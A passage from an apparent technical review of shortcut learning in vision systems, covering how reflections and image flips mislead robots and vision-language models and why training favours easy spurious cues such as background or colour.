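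| Policy and set-up | Nothing added | Matte panel | Mirror | Points lost with panel | Further points lost with mirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WALL-OSS, one | 67.5 | 25.8 | 21.7 | 41.7 | 4.2 |
| WALL-OSS, two | 67.5 | 34.2 | 15.0 | 33.3 | 19.2 |
| Awomo-0.5, one | 60.8 | 23.3 | 15.8 | 37.5 | 7.5 |
| Awomo-0.5, two | 60.8 | 39.2 | 6.7 | 21.7 | 32.5 |

With one mirror, most of the drop in performance would have occurred without any reflection. With two mirrors, the reflections lowered Awomo-0.5's performance more than the panels did. The average drops in the earlier table therefore overstate the effect of reflections, at least for these two policies and upright mirrors.

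Collisions do not explain all of the remaining difference. Across both policies and both set-ups, 77 runs succeeded without a mirror and with a panel but failed with a mirror. In 47 of them, the robot touched neither the mirror nor the panel.

The mirrored tabletop adds no obstacle, since it has the same position and size as the ordinary one. All five policies did worse on it, so the change in appearance must be responsible. But Liu and colleagues did not compare it with another unfamiliar surface, such as a boldly patterned table, which might also cause some of the drop in performance.

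#### Phantoms and missed grasps

VPP2's success rate on three tasks fell from 97.8 per cent on an ordinary tabletop to 4.4 per cent on a mirrored one. In 95.6 per cent of the mirrored runs, its gripper closed on nothing at least once and then lifted, which never happened on the ordinary tabletop. In the example Liu and colleagues illustrate, the gripper closes to one side of a real tube, which they interpret as a position error.

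The evidence for phantoms is weaker. A robot that reaches for an object in a mirror can be expected to keep pressing against the glass. In the runs that failed only with two mirrors and in which the robot touched both the mirrors and the panels, Awomo-0.5 spent an average of 32 per cent of its time in contact with the mirrors and 5 per cent with the panels. For WALL-OSS the figures were 44 and 24 per cent. These averages come from only seven Awomo-0.5 runs and six WALL-OSS runs.

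The researchers also tested whether a hint about the mirror would help the policies. They hid some blocks and cups from the main camera so that only their reflections were in its view, while some of the real objects were still visible in the robot's wrist cameras. Then they added a short hint to the instruction, saying that the visible objects were reflections in a mirror. WALL-OSS and Awomo-0.5 never completed the task, with or without the hint. Astra completed it once in five attempts without the hint, never with the short hint, and once with a longer description of the scene.

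Liu and colleagues found a similar problem when they ran two other policies, π0.5 and FastWAM, on a physical Franka arm, with 40 trials per condition. The success rate of π0.5 was 77.5 per cent without a mirror, 52.5 per cent with an upright mirror and 27.5 per cent on a mirrored tabletop. For FastWAM, the rates were 60, 30 and 10 per cent. Each policy stacked blocks in eight of ten trials on the ordinary table and in none on the mirrored one.

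### Agents that have to recognise themselves

In *MIRROR on the Wall* (Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues, 2026), simulated agents had to use a reflection rather than ignore it. A vision-language model controlled a body whose colour it could not see directly. The room contained an unmarked mirror and several coloured cubes, and the agent had to go to the cube that matched its body. The researchers tested eight models, and the reported rates are consistent with 21 runs per model in each condition.

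Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right cube most often, in 90.5 per cent of runs. But it also found the right cube in 52.4 per cent of runs without the mirror, when it could see nothing that revealed its body's colour. Ziliotto and colleagues attribute such successes to guessing or some shortcut in the set-up. In all of those runs, the model still named a colour for its body. Qwen 3.6 Plus's results are better evidence that a mirror can help, since its success rate fell from 71.4 per cent with a mirror to 14.3 per cent without one.

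Models often chose the wrong cube even when they had seen the mirror. Gemma4 26B saw it in every run but chose the right cube in only 57.1 per cent of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also saw the mirror every time, but fell to 14.3 per cent when the instruction included a false statement about the agent's colour. All eight models fell below 50 per cent when the room was cluttered and the reflection was partly hidden.

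Ziliotto and colleagues do not treat success as a sign of self-awareness. The condition without a mirror is the most useful part of their design here because it reveals correct answers that did not depend on the reflection. Accuracy in the room with the mirror includes both these answers and those that relied on the reflection, with no way to tell them apart.

### Is a phantom the result of a shortcut?

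Phantoms seem to fit the definition of a shortcut. In ordinary photographs, a patch that looks like a chair nearly always shows a chair at that place. A system trained on such photographs can treat the appearance of a chair as proof of its presence and still pass any test drawn from the same source. A photograph of a chair reflected in a mirror is then a conflict example, because the chair's appearance leads to the wrong answer.

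This cue is unusual because it belongs to the object. The shape of a chair is a core feature for naming what a picture shows, even when the chair is seen in a mirror. It becomes spurious only when the task is to say what stands at a particular place. Bell and Wang's argument that spuriousness depends on the task applies directly here, because the same rule on the same pixels can be right for a classifier and wrong for a robot.

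There are at least three other explanations for the errors, and the experiments bear on them differently.

Models may do badly on mirrors simply because their training data contains few of them, as they would on anything rare. The results with matte panels support this. The panels contain no misleading image, yet two policies did 22 to 42 points worse with them, although physical obstruction must account for part of that drop. Wu and colleagues' detectors also learned to separate real from reflected objects fairly well when trained on labelled examples. That result fits this explanation, but it would fit the shortcut explanation equally well, because adding conflict examples makes the shortcut less useful during training.

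The direction of the errors is more informative. A system that assumes an object is present wherever it appears should tend to mistake reflections for real objects, rather than make errors of all kinds. The long contact with the mirrors is a sign of this, based on 13 runs. In MIRA-Bench, models with this tendency should call reflected objects directly visible far more often than the reverse, but a single score for three linked questions doesn't show whether they do.

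Working out where a real chair is from its reflection requires knowing the position of the mirror's plane, as well as recognising that the chair is a reflection. Models are very poor at this. Qwen3.5-9B answered between 2.1 and 3.2 per cent of these questions correctly, slightly below chance, whichever combination of outlines and depth maps it received. People scored 79.3 per cent from the photographs alone, so the photographs usually contain the necessary information.

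The results with outlined mirrors also suggest that a shortcut does not explain every error. If a model's only fault were mistaking reflections for real objects, outlining the mirror should nearly eliminate errors on questions about what is reflected. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on those questions rose only from 32.2 to 32.6 per cent. The model may not have understood the outline, but that would also be a missing ability rather than a shortcut.

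Yin and colleagues also compared answers to questions about the same object. When GPT-5.4 had correctly judged both an object's visibility and its position, it still got 45.3 per cent of the questions about reaching or approaching that object wrong. When it had misjudged at least one, it got 63.9 per cent wrong. Bad decisions were more common when the model had misread the reflection, but a large share of them occurred when it had not.

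**Unclear or wrong labels.** A depth model trained on the NYU-v2 recordings that Yang and colleagues criticise would learn from its labels to predict distances behind the glass, and a test on the same recordings would count those predictions as correct. Ordinary detection datasets have a related problem, as they usually do not record whether an object is real or reflected. A detector trained on them cannot mark the difference, and if it draws a box around a reflected chair, an annotator might have drawn the same box.

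Shortcut learning is therefore a plausible explanation for phantoms in systems that locate objects, but it does not explain most of the errors in these experiments. Unfamiliar surroundings, obstruction and weak spatial reasoning account for at least as many. A better test would compare a mirrored table with an equally unfamiliar non-reflective one, and count how often the robot arm reaches for the reflection.

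### Cyclists on the back of a van

Printed pictures can also cause false detections. MIT Technology Review's *This Image Is Why Self-Driving Cars Come Loaded* describes image-recognition software that mistook cyclists pictured on the back of a van for real ones. Researchers at Cognata, which builds simulators for testing self-driving software, identified the problem. The example illustrates a weakness in the software, not a road accident.

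When software detects cyclists in a picture on a van, the category is right but nobody is there, as with a mirror. A shortcut explains this error better than it explains the mirror error, because the software does not need to reconstruct a reflected scene to avoid it. It only has to detect that the cyclists are flat, stay fixed to the van and are cut off at its edges. Unlike a picture, though, a reflection usually shows something that exists elsewhere. A driver who sees a cyclist reflected in a shop window should not brake as if the cyclist were at the window, but there may well be one around the corner.

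The usual protection is a second kind of sensor. Danny Atsmon, Cognata's chief executive, told MIT Technology Review that lidar, which measures distances with a laser, cannot sense glass, that radar senses mainly metal, and that images can fool a camera. A lidar would measure a flat surface on the back of the van where the camera detects people, and the car could use this disagreement as evidence that the cyclists are not real. This check can fail with a mirror, because the depth sensors in the work of Yin and colleagues follow the same reflected light as the camera and can also place the reflected object behind the glass.

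## Images flipped left to right

Flipping a photograph left to right reverses the whole image. If the image is $W$ pixels wide and its columns are numbered from 0, a pixel in column $x$ moves to column $W-1-x$ and stays in its row. A chair on the left ends up on the right, but it still stands where it appears to in the flipped scene. A mirror in a room, by contrast, reverses only the part of a photograph inside its frame, and the objects reflected in it appear to stand where they don't.

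Strictly, a flat mirror reverses front and back. *Chirality Through Classical Physics* (2020) explains that people call this a left-right reversal because they compare the image with someone who has turned round to face them. An object is chiral if no rotation makes it match its mirror image. A plain drinking glass is not chiral, so a flipped photograph of one looks like an ordinary photograph from another viewpoint. A hand is chiral, so a flipped photograph of a right hand looks like a photograph of a left hand.

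### Enlarging the training set

A photograph of a cow still shows a cow when it is flipped left to right. Training programs therefore flip each photograph with a probability of 50 per cent every time they use it, which turns $N$ labelled photographs into up to $2N$ different inputs without extra labelling.

In *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, Jordan (2024) measured the benefit of flipping training images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny images in ten classes, flipping raised a small network's average accuracy from 93.0 to 94.0 per cent after 40 passes through the data. On ImageNet, it raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 59.0 to 61.8 per cent with light cropping. With heavy cropping, which already varies the images a lot, flipping brought no real gain (66.8 per cent without it and 66.5 with it).

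Flipping relies on two assumptions. The label has to remain correct, and flipped images should be about as likely to occur in use as the originals. Lin, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Visual Chirality*, write the second assumption as

$$D(x) = D(T(x))$$

where $D(x)$ is the probability of image $x$ and $T$ is the flip. This is a statement about a whole collection of images. Hands satisfy it fairly well despite being chiral, because left and right hands are about equally common. A symmetrical object fails it if photographers always show the same side.

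### When the label survives

For a cow in a field, the label "cow" is as correct after the flip as before. The same goes for most everyday categories.

Flipping an image can change or destroy the text in it. A photograph of house number 18 in a plain typeface becomes a readable 81, which makes the label "18" wrong. Most other numbers turn into shapes that are not digits. Jordan switched flipping off when training on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

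Flipping a photograph of a road sign left to right can change the sign's meaning. An arrow meaning "turn left ahead" becomes one meaning "turn right ahead". Suppose the two signs are equally common and the training program flips half of the photographs without changing their labels. Half of the left-pointing arrows then carry the label "right", and a model minimises its average loss by giving each answer a probability of 50 per cent, because the only feature that distinguishes the two signs no longer predicts the label. A no-entry sign, a plain bar on a disc, looks the same when flipped.

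**Medical scans.** By convention, the patient's right side appears on the left of a CT slice, so a tumour in the right kidney appears on the left of the image. A flip moves it to the right, where a doctor would read it as a tumour in the left kidney. The label "right kidney" is then wrong, but "kidney tumour" is still correct. If the task is to detect situs inversus, a rare condition in which the organs are reversed, a flip makes a healthy patient's scan look like a positive case.

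When a flip changes the label in a predictable way, the program can flip the image and change the label to match. *SVQA-R1* (2025), a method for training models on spatial questions, pairs flipped images with reversed left-right answers and adjusted box coordinates. This approach works for left and right arrows. It works less well for a flipped abdominal image, because changing "right kidney" to "left kidney" still leaves the liver on the wrong side.

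### Detecting a flip

If flipped images were exactly as likely as originals, no classifier could tell them apart better than chance, which is 50 per cent. Lin and colleagues tested this with 700,000 Instagram photographs of people. They took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it to label each photograph "flipped" or "not flipped", placing each original in the same batch as its flipped copy. They did the same with FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 portraits.

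| Training images | Preparation | Accuracy, same collection (%) | Accuracy, other collection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Whole image resized | 92 | 57 |
| Instagram | Random crops | 80 | 59 |
| Instagram, no text | Random crops | 74 | 55 |
| FFHQ faces | Resized, then cropped slightly | 81 | 60 |

The other collection was a random set of Flickr photographs in the first three rows and LFW, an older set of faces, in the last row. The Flickr scores are low partly because Flickr has landscapes and close-ups as well as people.

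To find the cues, the researchers used attribution maps, which mark the regions of an image that most affected the output. Text was the main cue. They then grouped the most influential regions of text-free photographs into 500 clusters, several of which were easy to interpret. One cluster showed watches, which people usually wear on the left wrist, and another showed buttoned shirts, which tend to fasten on a consistent side. Phones formed a third, and SciTechDaily's *How AI Sees Through the Looking Glass* (2020), an account from Cornell University, notes that most people carry them in the right hand.

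Some of the phones belonged to people photographing themselves in a mirror. The mirror reverses the person even though the photograph has not been flipped, so the writing on their shirt reads backwards until someone flips the picture. Such photographs are conflict examples for a classifier that relies on text.

In faces, the maps highlighted the hair parting, the eyes and the beard. About two in three people with a visible parting had it on the same side, and more than two thirds looked towards the left. Lin and colleagues can only guess why beards are a cue, and one guess is the effect of shaving with the right hand.

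### How the camera gives the answer away

The researchers wanted to study cues like these, which concern people and their habits. But their first networks often relied on the corners of the image, where there was little to see. The networks were detecting traces of how cameras and software produce image files.

Most digital cameras place a grid of coloured filters over the sensor, so each pixel measures only red, green or blue. In a typical grid, one row runs green, red, green, red, and the next runs blue, green, blue, green. Software then estimates the two missing colours at each pixel from neighbouring pixels. This step, called demosaicing, leaves faint traces of the grid. If the image has an even width, the top row starts with green and ends with red, so the top row of a flipped copy starts with red. If the width is odd, each row starts and ends with the same colour, so flipping leaves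 the pattern unchanged.

JPEG compression adds a second grid by dividing the image into blocks, starting from the left edge. The blocks for colour usually cover 16 by 16 pixels. An image 100 pixels wide has room for six whole blocks, and the four columns left over at the right edge form an incomplete block, which JPEG treats differently. In a flipped copy, the leftover columns are at the left edge, which never happens in an original.

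The first trace fails to reveal a flip only if the image's width is odd, and the second only if the width is a multiple of 16. No width is both, so an image that has gone through both steps always carries a clue to whether it was flipped.

Lin and colleagues express the general rule as a comparison. Let $J$ be the processing and $T$ the flip. If $J(T(x)) = T(J(x))$ for every image, processing a reversed scene gives the same file as reversing a processed one, and the processing adds no clue. They checked the rule on images of random coloured noise, which contain no shirts or watches and are as likely as their flipped copies before processing. Networks trained from scratch gave these results:

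| Processing | 99 pixels wide | 100 pixels wide | 112 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demosaicing | Chance | Near perfect | Near perfect |
| JPEG | Near perfect | Near perfect | Chance |
| Both | Near perfect | Near perfect | Near perfect |

A network can therefore use a shortcut on the test for flipped images too, and score almost 100 per cent without learning anything about the visible world.

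Random cropping helps because it hides where a grid begins. With cropped noise images, networks' accuracy fell to chance if the images had gone through only one of the two steps. It was still 100 per cent if they had gone through both, because cropping does not move one grid relative to the other. In an original with the filter pattern above, every JPEG block starts on a column of green and blue filters, while in a flipped copy every block starts on a column of red and green ones.

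For the real photographs, the researchers combined random cropping with a network already trained to recognise objects, hoping that it would rely on visible things rather than faint traces. The attribution maps moved from the corners to collars and phones. The resized version led the cropped one by 12 points on Instagram but did slightly worse on Flickr, as expected if part of that lead came from a shortcut. However, some clusters still centred on sharp edges, and Lin and colleagues suspect that traces of processing remained. The 80 and 74 per cent figures may therefore be partly due to traces left by the camera.

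### The mirror error

Training on flipped copies does not guarantee that a model treats an image and its flip alike. Yang and Patras (2015), in *Mirror, mirror on the wall, tell me, is the error small?*, studied programs that mark points on a body or face, such as the wrists or the corners of the eyes. They ran each program on an image and on its flip, reversed the second result and measured how far apart the two were:

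$$e_m = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert x_k - x'_k \rVert$$

Here $K$ is the number of points, $x_k$ is the position of point $k$ in the original image, and $x'_k$ is its position in the flipped copy, after reversal. Suppose an image is 400 pixels wide and the program puts the left wrist 100 pixels from the left edge. In the flipped copy, that wrist looks like a right wrist, and the program puts it at 280. Reversing gives 400 − 280 = 120, and the label changes back to "left wrist". The two answers are 20 pixels apart, or 10 per cent of the body's size if the body measures 200 pixels.

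Two programs that locate points on the body were about as accurate on flipped photographs as on the originals, but they made different mistakes on the two versions, which balanced out in the average. On 1,000 sports photographs, the first program located 55.6 per cent of points correctly in the originals and 56.0 per cent in the flips, and the second located 61.6 and 61.4 per cent. Between the two versions, the predicted position of a wrist differed by about 18 per cent of body size for the first program and about 20 per cent for the second. Both had trained on flipped copies, so a lack of reversed examples was not the cause.

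Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *The Devil is in the Details*, later found an arithmetical cause of disagreement between results from original and flipped images in newer body-pose programs. The software measured an image's width by counting pixels, when it should have counted the gaps between them, of which there is one fewer. With an output grid four times coarser than the input, the result from the flipped image was off by three quarters of a grid cell. Averaging the two results, a common way to improve accuracy, left an error of about 1.5 input pixels. That error matters in a benchmark that rewards precision but is far too small to explain the disagreement about the wrists.

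The mirror error is useful because researchers can compute it without knowing the correct answers. In the 2015 tests, its correlation with the true error was about 0.6 to 0.7 for bodies and 0.64 to 0.74 for faces. When Yang and Patras picked the 150 face images with the largest mirror error out of 689, more than 70 per cent were also among the 150 with the largest true error for the same program. Picking at random would have given an overlap of 22 per cent.

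A small mirror error is weaker evidence, since a classifier can make the same mistake on both images. If a photograph shows a cow on sand, the flipped copy does too, so a classifier that uses only the ground will label both "camel" and pass the check.

### Left and right in vision-language models

The correct answer to some questions changes when the image is flipped, so a model that gives the same answer for both versions is wrong at least once. Early results were poor, and *What's left can't be right* (2023) reports that larger CLIP models were no better than smaller ones at telling left from right.

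Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, tested five open VLMs on 383 questions about which of two objects is further left or right in the picture. Accuracy ranged from 72 to 93 per cent. The models gave the same answer to a photograph and its flip on 6 to 46 per cent of questions. Qwen2.5-VL-3B did this most often, and it answered "left" 71 per cent of the time although "left" was correct only 48 per cent of the time.

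A vision transformer attaches a code to each patch of the image, giving its row and column. To find the source of the answers, the researchers renumbered the columns from right to left without changing any pixels. On 84 to 93 per cent of the questions, the models then gave the same answer as they had for the flipped photograph. Reversing the position numbers inside the language model changed hardly any answers. The models therefore depend on the vision encoder's column codes to tell left from right.

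But with only two possible answers, any disturbance can look like a reversal. Shifting the codes by half the image's width also changed about 80 per cent of the answers that had been right for both versions. Random reorderings are better evidence, because they changed answers more often when they reversed the order of the two objects than when they kept it.

Users often want to know about the subject's own left and right, not the side of the picture. If a person faces the camera, their left hand is on the right of the image. *MirrorQA* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,549 questions about the subject's own left and right, such as which eye is open or which paw a wolf has raised. Despite its name, the benchmark is not about real mirrors, which Yin and colleagues cover.

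People scored 99.3 per cent on MirrorQA, compared with 42.5 for guessing. ChatGPT-5 got 49.0 per cent without worked examples and 52.0 with three, and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 59.5 and 61.0. Llava-v1.6-7B, a small open model, got the highest score of any model, 65.4 per cent, after further training on the benchmark's training questions. Both commercial models date from 2025, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the best models of late 2026 would do.

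Two models took both tests. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 90.1 per cent on left and right in the picture but 45.3 on MirrorQA, and InternVL3-8B scored 93.2 and 43.6. Both can evidently tell left from right in most images, so their low MirrorQA scores may come mainly from failing to take the subject's point of view or to identify the correct limb. MirrorQA attributes 55 per cent of Gemini's errors, which were sorted by hand, to confusing the viewer's side with the subject's. That figure is uncertain, because in a question with two options every wrong answer is a reversal, whatever caused it.

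Medical images add another complication because a model may know where organs usually are. Wolf, Hillenhagen and colleagues (2025), in *Your other Left!*, randomly rotated and flipped abdominal CT slices and asked four VLMs whether one organ was, for example, to the left of another. All four scored about 50 per cent, which is chance. GPT-4o's left-right answers matched the image 50.6 per cent of the time and standard anatomy 75.7 per cent of the time. The models were instructed to go by the image, but a model that took "right" to mean the patient's right would produce the same pattern.

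A second experiment suggests that GPT-4o can see the organs' positions. With letters printed on the organs, it scored about 60 per cent when the question named both the organs and the letters, and more than 85 per cent when the question mentioned only the letters. The organ names were prompting an answer from memory, a shortcut that works for most patients but fails for those who have situs inversus or whose organs have moved after surgery. Wolf and colleagues warn that the consequences for such patients could be severe.

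## Why training favours the easier cue

Two rules can have the same average loss, as the animal rule and the ground rule did for cows and camels, and the ERM formula then favours neither. But training starts from arbitrary weights, moves in small steps and stops after a limited time, and each of these can favour one rule. A classifier with only two weights shows some of these effects, but not all of them.

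### A classifier with two weights

Let the label $y$ be +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. The core feature $x_1$, the animal's shape, always equals $y$. The spurious cue $x_2$, the ground, is either +3 or −3 and has the same sign as the label in 95 per cent of photographs. A logistic classifier computes a score, the weighted sum $s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and gives "cow" the probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$.

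Both weights start at zero, so at first every photograph gets 50 per cent. With a step size of 1, the first step of training changes each weight by half the average of feature times label:

$$w_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\times 1 = 0.5, \qquad w_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.95\times 3 - 0.05\times 3) = 1.35$$

For a cow on grass the score is 0.5 + 3 × 1.35 = 4.55, which gives a probability of 99 per cent for "cow". For a cow on sand it is 0.5 − 4.05 = −3.55, which gives 3 per cent. The classifier now gets every conflict example wrong, although it would have got every photograph right with a positive weight on the animal alone.

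The cue influences the first step more than the core feature does because it is larger, and this advantage would shrink if the cue were less reliable. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves such a condition for a simple network with separate parts for the two features. If the cue agrees with the label in a share $\alpha$ of the examples, it dominates early training when its strength times $(2\alpha - 1)$ exceeds the strength of the core feature. The loss on conflict examples then rises from the start. In our example, it rises from 0.69 to 3.58 in one step.

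Each photograph changes the weights in proportion to the probability that the model gives to the wrong answer. After the first step, the conflict examples, the 5 per cent of photographs with misleading ground, have almost five times as much effect as all the others together, and they reduce the cue's weight.

| Steps | Weight on animal | Weight on ground | Probability of right answer, ground agrees | Probability of right answer, ground misleads |
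|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.35 | 99% | 3% |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 97% | 11% |
| 10 | 1.10 | 0.76 | 97% | 24% |
| 23 | 1.87 | 0.61 | 98% | 51% |

The model classifies every training photograph correctly from the 23rd step on. The weight on the ground keeps falling until the opposing pulls on it balance, at $\tfrac{1}{6}\ln(0.95/0.05)$, or about 0.49. The weight on the animal grows without limit, so the ratio of the ground's weight to the animal's tends to zero. But the animal's weight grows only logarithmically, and the ground's contribution to the score takes between five and six million steps to fall to a tenth of the animal's.

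If the cue is right in every training example, no example reduces its weight. The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ are 0.5 and 1.5 after one step and stay in the ratio 1 to 3 as training continues. A cow on sand would get a score of $w_1 - 3w_2 = -8w_1$, so the classifier is wrong about every conflict example, and more training makes it more confident in these wrong answers.

Waterbirds resembles the 95 per cent case, but the ResNet-50 that fitted all the training images still misclassified 40 per cent of the test group on which it did worst. Something in real networks or real photographs must prevent the recovery shown in the table.

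### Simplicity bias

In the example, animal and ground each need a single weight, but a real core feature is hard to compute. The outline of a cow requires many layers of processing, whereas the colour of the ground does not. Training tends to find simple functions that fit the data, a tendency called simplicity bias.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured simplicity by counting the straight pieces a decision boundary needs. One piece is enough if all positive examples lie to the right of a point and all negative ones to the left, but the boundary needs six if positive and negative examples alternate in seven slabs along a line.

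They then built images by stacking a handwritten digit on top of a small photograph. One class paired a 0 with a car and the other paired a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, reached 95.4 per cent accuracy at telling the cars from the trucks without any digits. But on the combined images, GoogLeNet and three other networks used only the digit. Replacing the photograph with one from a random image left their outputs essentially unchanged, while replacing the digit reduced their accuracy to chance.

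The harder feature got nothing here, whereas in the two-weight example the animal still gets a quarter of the total weight even when the other cue is always right.

Shah and colleagues also ran a test that resembles the 95 per cent case. They gave small networks one simple feature that was right 95 per cent of the time and many seven-slab features that were always right. The networks scored between 94.0 and 94.9 per cent on new examples and did not use the slabs, even after a search over four training settings. Without the simple feature, the same networks learned the slabs and scored 100 per cent. A network can therefore rely on a simple cue over a more accurate one, which lowers its score even on an ordinary test set.

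*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a label that depends on whether two inputs agree (the XOR function), so no straight boundary can separate the two classes. A two-layer network can learn this label from a known number of examples, but the paper proves that the same number is no longer enough once the data contains a spurious cue that a straight boundary can use.

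It is less clear how far this applies to photographs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that the earlier experiments used partly artificial images because a "feature" is hard to define in natural ones. In the experiment with stacked digits and photographs, ordinary training doesn't arrive at networks that use both halves, but *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) finds such networks with a method that works on the most important directions in the weights.

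### Gradient starvation

A likely reason a network learns nothing about the trucks is that the digit leaves it no errors to correct. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term "gradient starvation" for this effect, in which features learned early in training take away the gradient the network would have used to learn the others.

In the two-weight classifier with a cue that is always right, the score after one step is 5, so the model gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.7 per cent. The second step therefore adds only 0.007 to the weight on the animal. Without the cue, the score would be 0.5 and the second step would add 0.38, or 56 times as much.

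*Gradient Starvation* (2020) turns this into a definition. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if making $i$ stronger lowers the trained network's response to $j$:

$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0$$

Here $s_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $z_j^*$ is the response to feature $j$ at the end of training. The paper proves that this happens with cross-entropy loss when two features differ in strength and the examples mix them slightly. The proof treats the network as linear in its parameters, which is accurate only for extremely wide networks. The same thing happened in an experiment with a network of 500 hidden units. The points of two classes formed interlocking curves, and the network learned a curved boundary. With the curves just far enough apart for a straight line to fit between them, the network learned a nearly straight boundary and ignored the points' vertical position.

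A test of the explanation on images added a penalty on large scores, so that a network could not become confident from one feature and stop learning. The images were handwritten digits coloured red or green. The colour matched the label in 80 to 90 per cent of the training images but only 10 per cent of the test images. The network trained without the penalty scored 23.7 per cent on the test images, and the one trained with it scored 68.4 per cent. Both networks had learned the colour, since both scored 9.4 per cent when given only colour, but the penalised one had also learned the digits.

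The coloured digits do not isolate gradient starvation, though. A quarter of the images were deliberately mislabelled, so digit shape can predict at most 75 per cent of the labels. Colour predicts more, so ERM would favour it even without gradient starvation. The researchers also tuned the penalty on the test images. On the CelebA hair-colour task, where the core feature should be sufficient, a variant of the penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4 to 83.2 per cent. This is better evidence, but the variant had four settings to tune.

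*Gradient Starvation* gives the example of a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move. Because the arrow is never wrong, a network that learns to follow it gets every page right, and training doesn't push it to learn chess. A few misleading arrows would keep the gradient from vanishing, as the cows on sand did, unless the network could get those pages right in some other way.

### Large margins

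The margin of a training example is its score times its label, so a positive margin means a right answer. If a linear classifier can get every training example right and is trained indefinitely, its weights approach the direction that makes the smallest margin as large as possible for a given size of the weights.

In the two-weight example, if the ground always agrees with the animal, the smallest weights that give every photograph a margin of at least 1 are 0.1 for the animal and 0.3 for the ground. If even one photograph among millions conflicts, the smallest weights are 1 and 0, which are about three times the size overall. On this account, a shortcut should disappear whenever the training set contains any exceptions.

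Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, explain this puzzle by arguing that some real examples of a class are harder to fit than others. They fitted linear classifiers to handwritten digits and found that the size of the weights needed for a margin of 1 grew with the number of training images, probably because a larger set contains more hard examples. Fitting a small group of conflict examples by their core features therefore takes smaller weights than fitting the whole dataset that way. The solution with the smallest weights uses the cue for the majority and adds just enough of the core features to get the conflict examples right.

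Let $r$ be the size of the core weights needed for the conflict examples alone, divided by the size needed for all examples. For a cue with values +1 and −1, Nagarajan and colleagues prove roughly that

$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{\text{cue}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1$$

If $r$ is 0.04, the weight on the cue is at least 0.6. Reversing the cue then reduces the margin by 1.2, so an image that had a margin of 1 is misclassified. As the conflict group grows and $r$ approaches 1, the upper limit falls to zero.

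They found a second effect, which arises from limited training even without awkward images. It is the slow decline of the cue in the two-weight example, where the ratio of the weights falls only as one over the logarithm of training time. To isolate this effect, they made a dataset in which every image appeared once with a helpful cue and once with a misleading one, then copied the helpful versions until they outnumbered the misleading ones ten to one. The copies added no new awkward cases, yet networks trained on the copied data relied more on the cue, both for digits and for small photographs.

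Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, add noise instead. Their data has a core feature of size 1 that is always right, a cue of size 10 that is right 90 per cent of the time, and 298 random numbers unrelated to the label. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples for 50,000 passes. It classified all of these correctly, but scored below 40 per cent on a test set in which the cue was usually wrong, and about 30 per cent on new conflict examples alone.

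The random numbers let the classifier keep relying on the cue. Each conflict example has its own random pattern, so the classifier can correct its answer on that example by putting weight on the pattern. The gain for the conflict examples grows in proportion to the number of random dimensions, while the disturbance to the other examples grows only with the square root of that number. With enough dimensions and a large enough cue, using the cue and correcting the conflict examples this way takes smaller weights than relying mainly on the core feature. The two-weight example recovered because it had no random numbers to use for such corrections.

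Puli and colleagues also prove that the core feature is the only solution if every example must have the same margin and there are fewer dimensions than examples. This supports their view that training favours the cue because it keeps pushing margins higher, since the core feature gives equal margins, unlike the cue.

### Memorising the conflict examples

A network with millions of parameters can memorise individual photographs without any extra random inputs, because every photograph differs from the others in many irrelevant details. Sagawa and colleagues describe the result as a bias towards memorising as few examples as possible.

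Their artificial dataset has 3,000 examples, of which 300 are conflict examples, where the cue is misleading. The cue's measurements are clear, while the core feature's are very noisy. The best rule that uses only the core feature gets about 16 per cent of examples wrong, so a model that follows it would have to memorise about 480 examples, compared with 300 for a model that follows the cue. The largest models had a worst-group error of about 55 per cent, against 28.5 per cent for the best small one. When the researchers made helpful and misleading cues equally common, the large models did better than the small ones.

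Sagawa and colleagues found the same pattern on CelebA, a dataset of face photographs. They trained a small ResNet at widths from 1 to 96, giving the rare groups more weight so that each group had the same total influence. The narrowest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6 per cent. The widest networks, which fitted every training image, had a worst-group test error of over 60 per cent, although their average error was lower than the narrowest network's.

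Giving the rare groups extra weight can't help once a model classifies every training image correctly, because the solution training eventually reaches depends on which examples exist, not on how much each counts. A small model cannot memorise the training images, so the extra weight forces it to find a pattern that works for all groups. Without the extra weight, small and large models both did badly on the worst group, so size alone does not explain shortcuts in ordinary training. Puli and colleagues' classifier had only 300 parameters for 1,000 examples and still learned a shortcut.

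### How easily a cue can be read

In the two-weight example, the cue's size of 3 stood for its availability, which takes many forms in real images. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) define availability as how easily a model can extract a feature. They distinguish it from predictivity, which is how often the feature points to the right label. They measure shortcut bias against the best possible classifier for the same data, because some use of a cue can be statistically justified.

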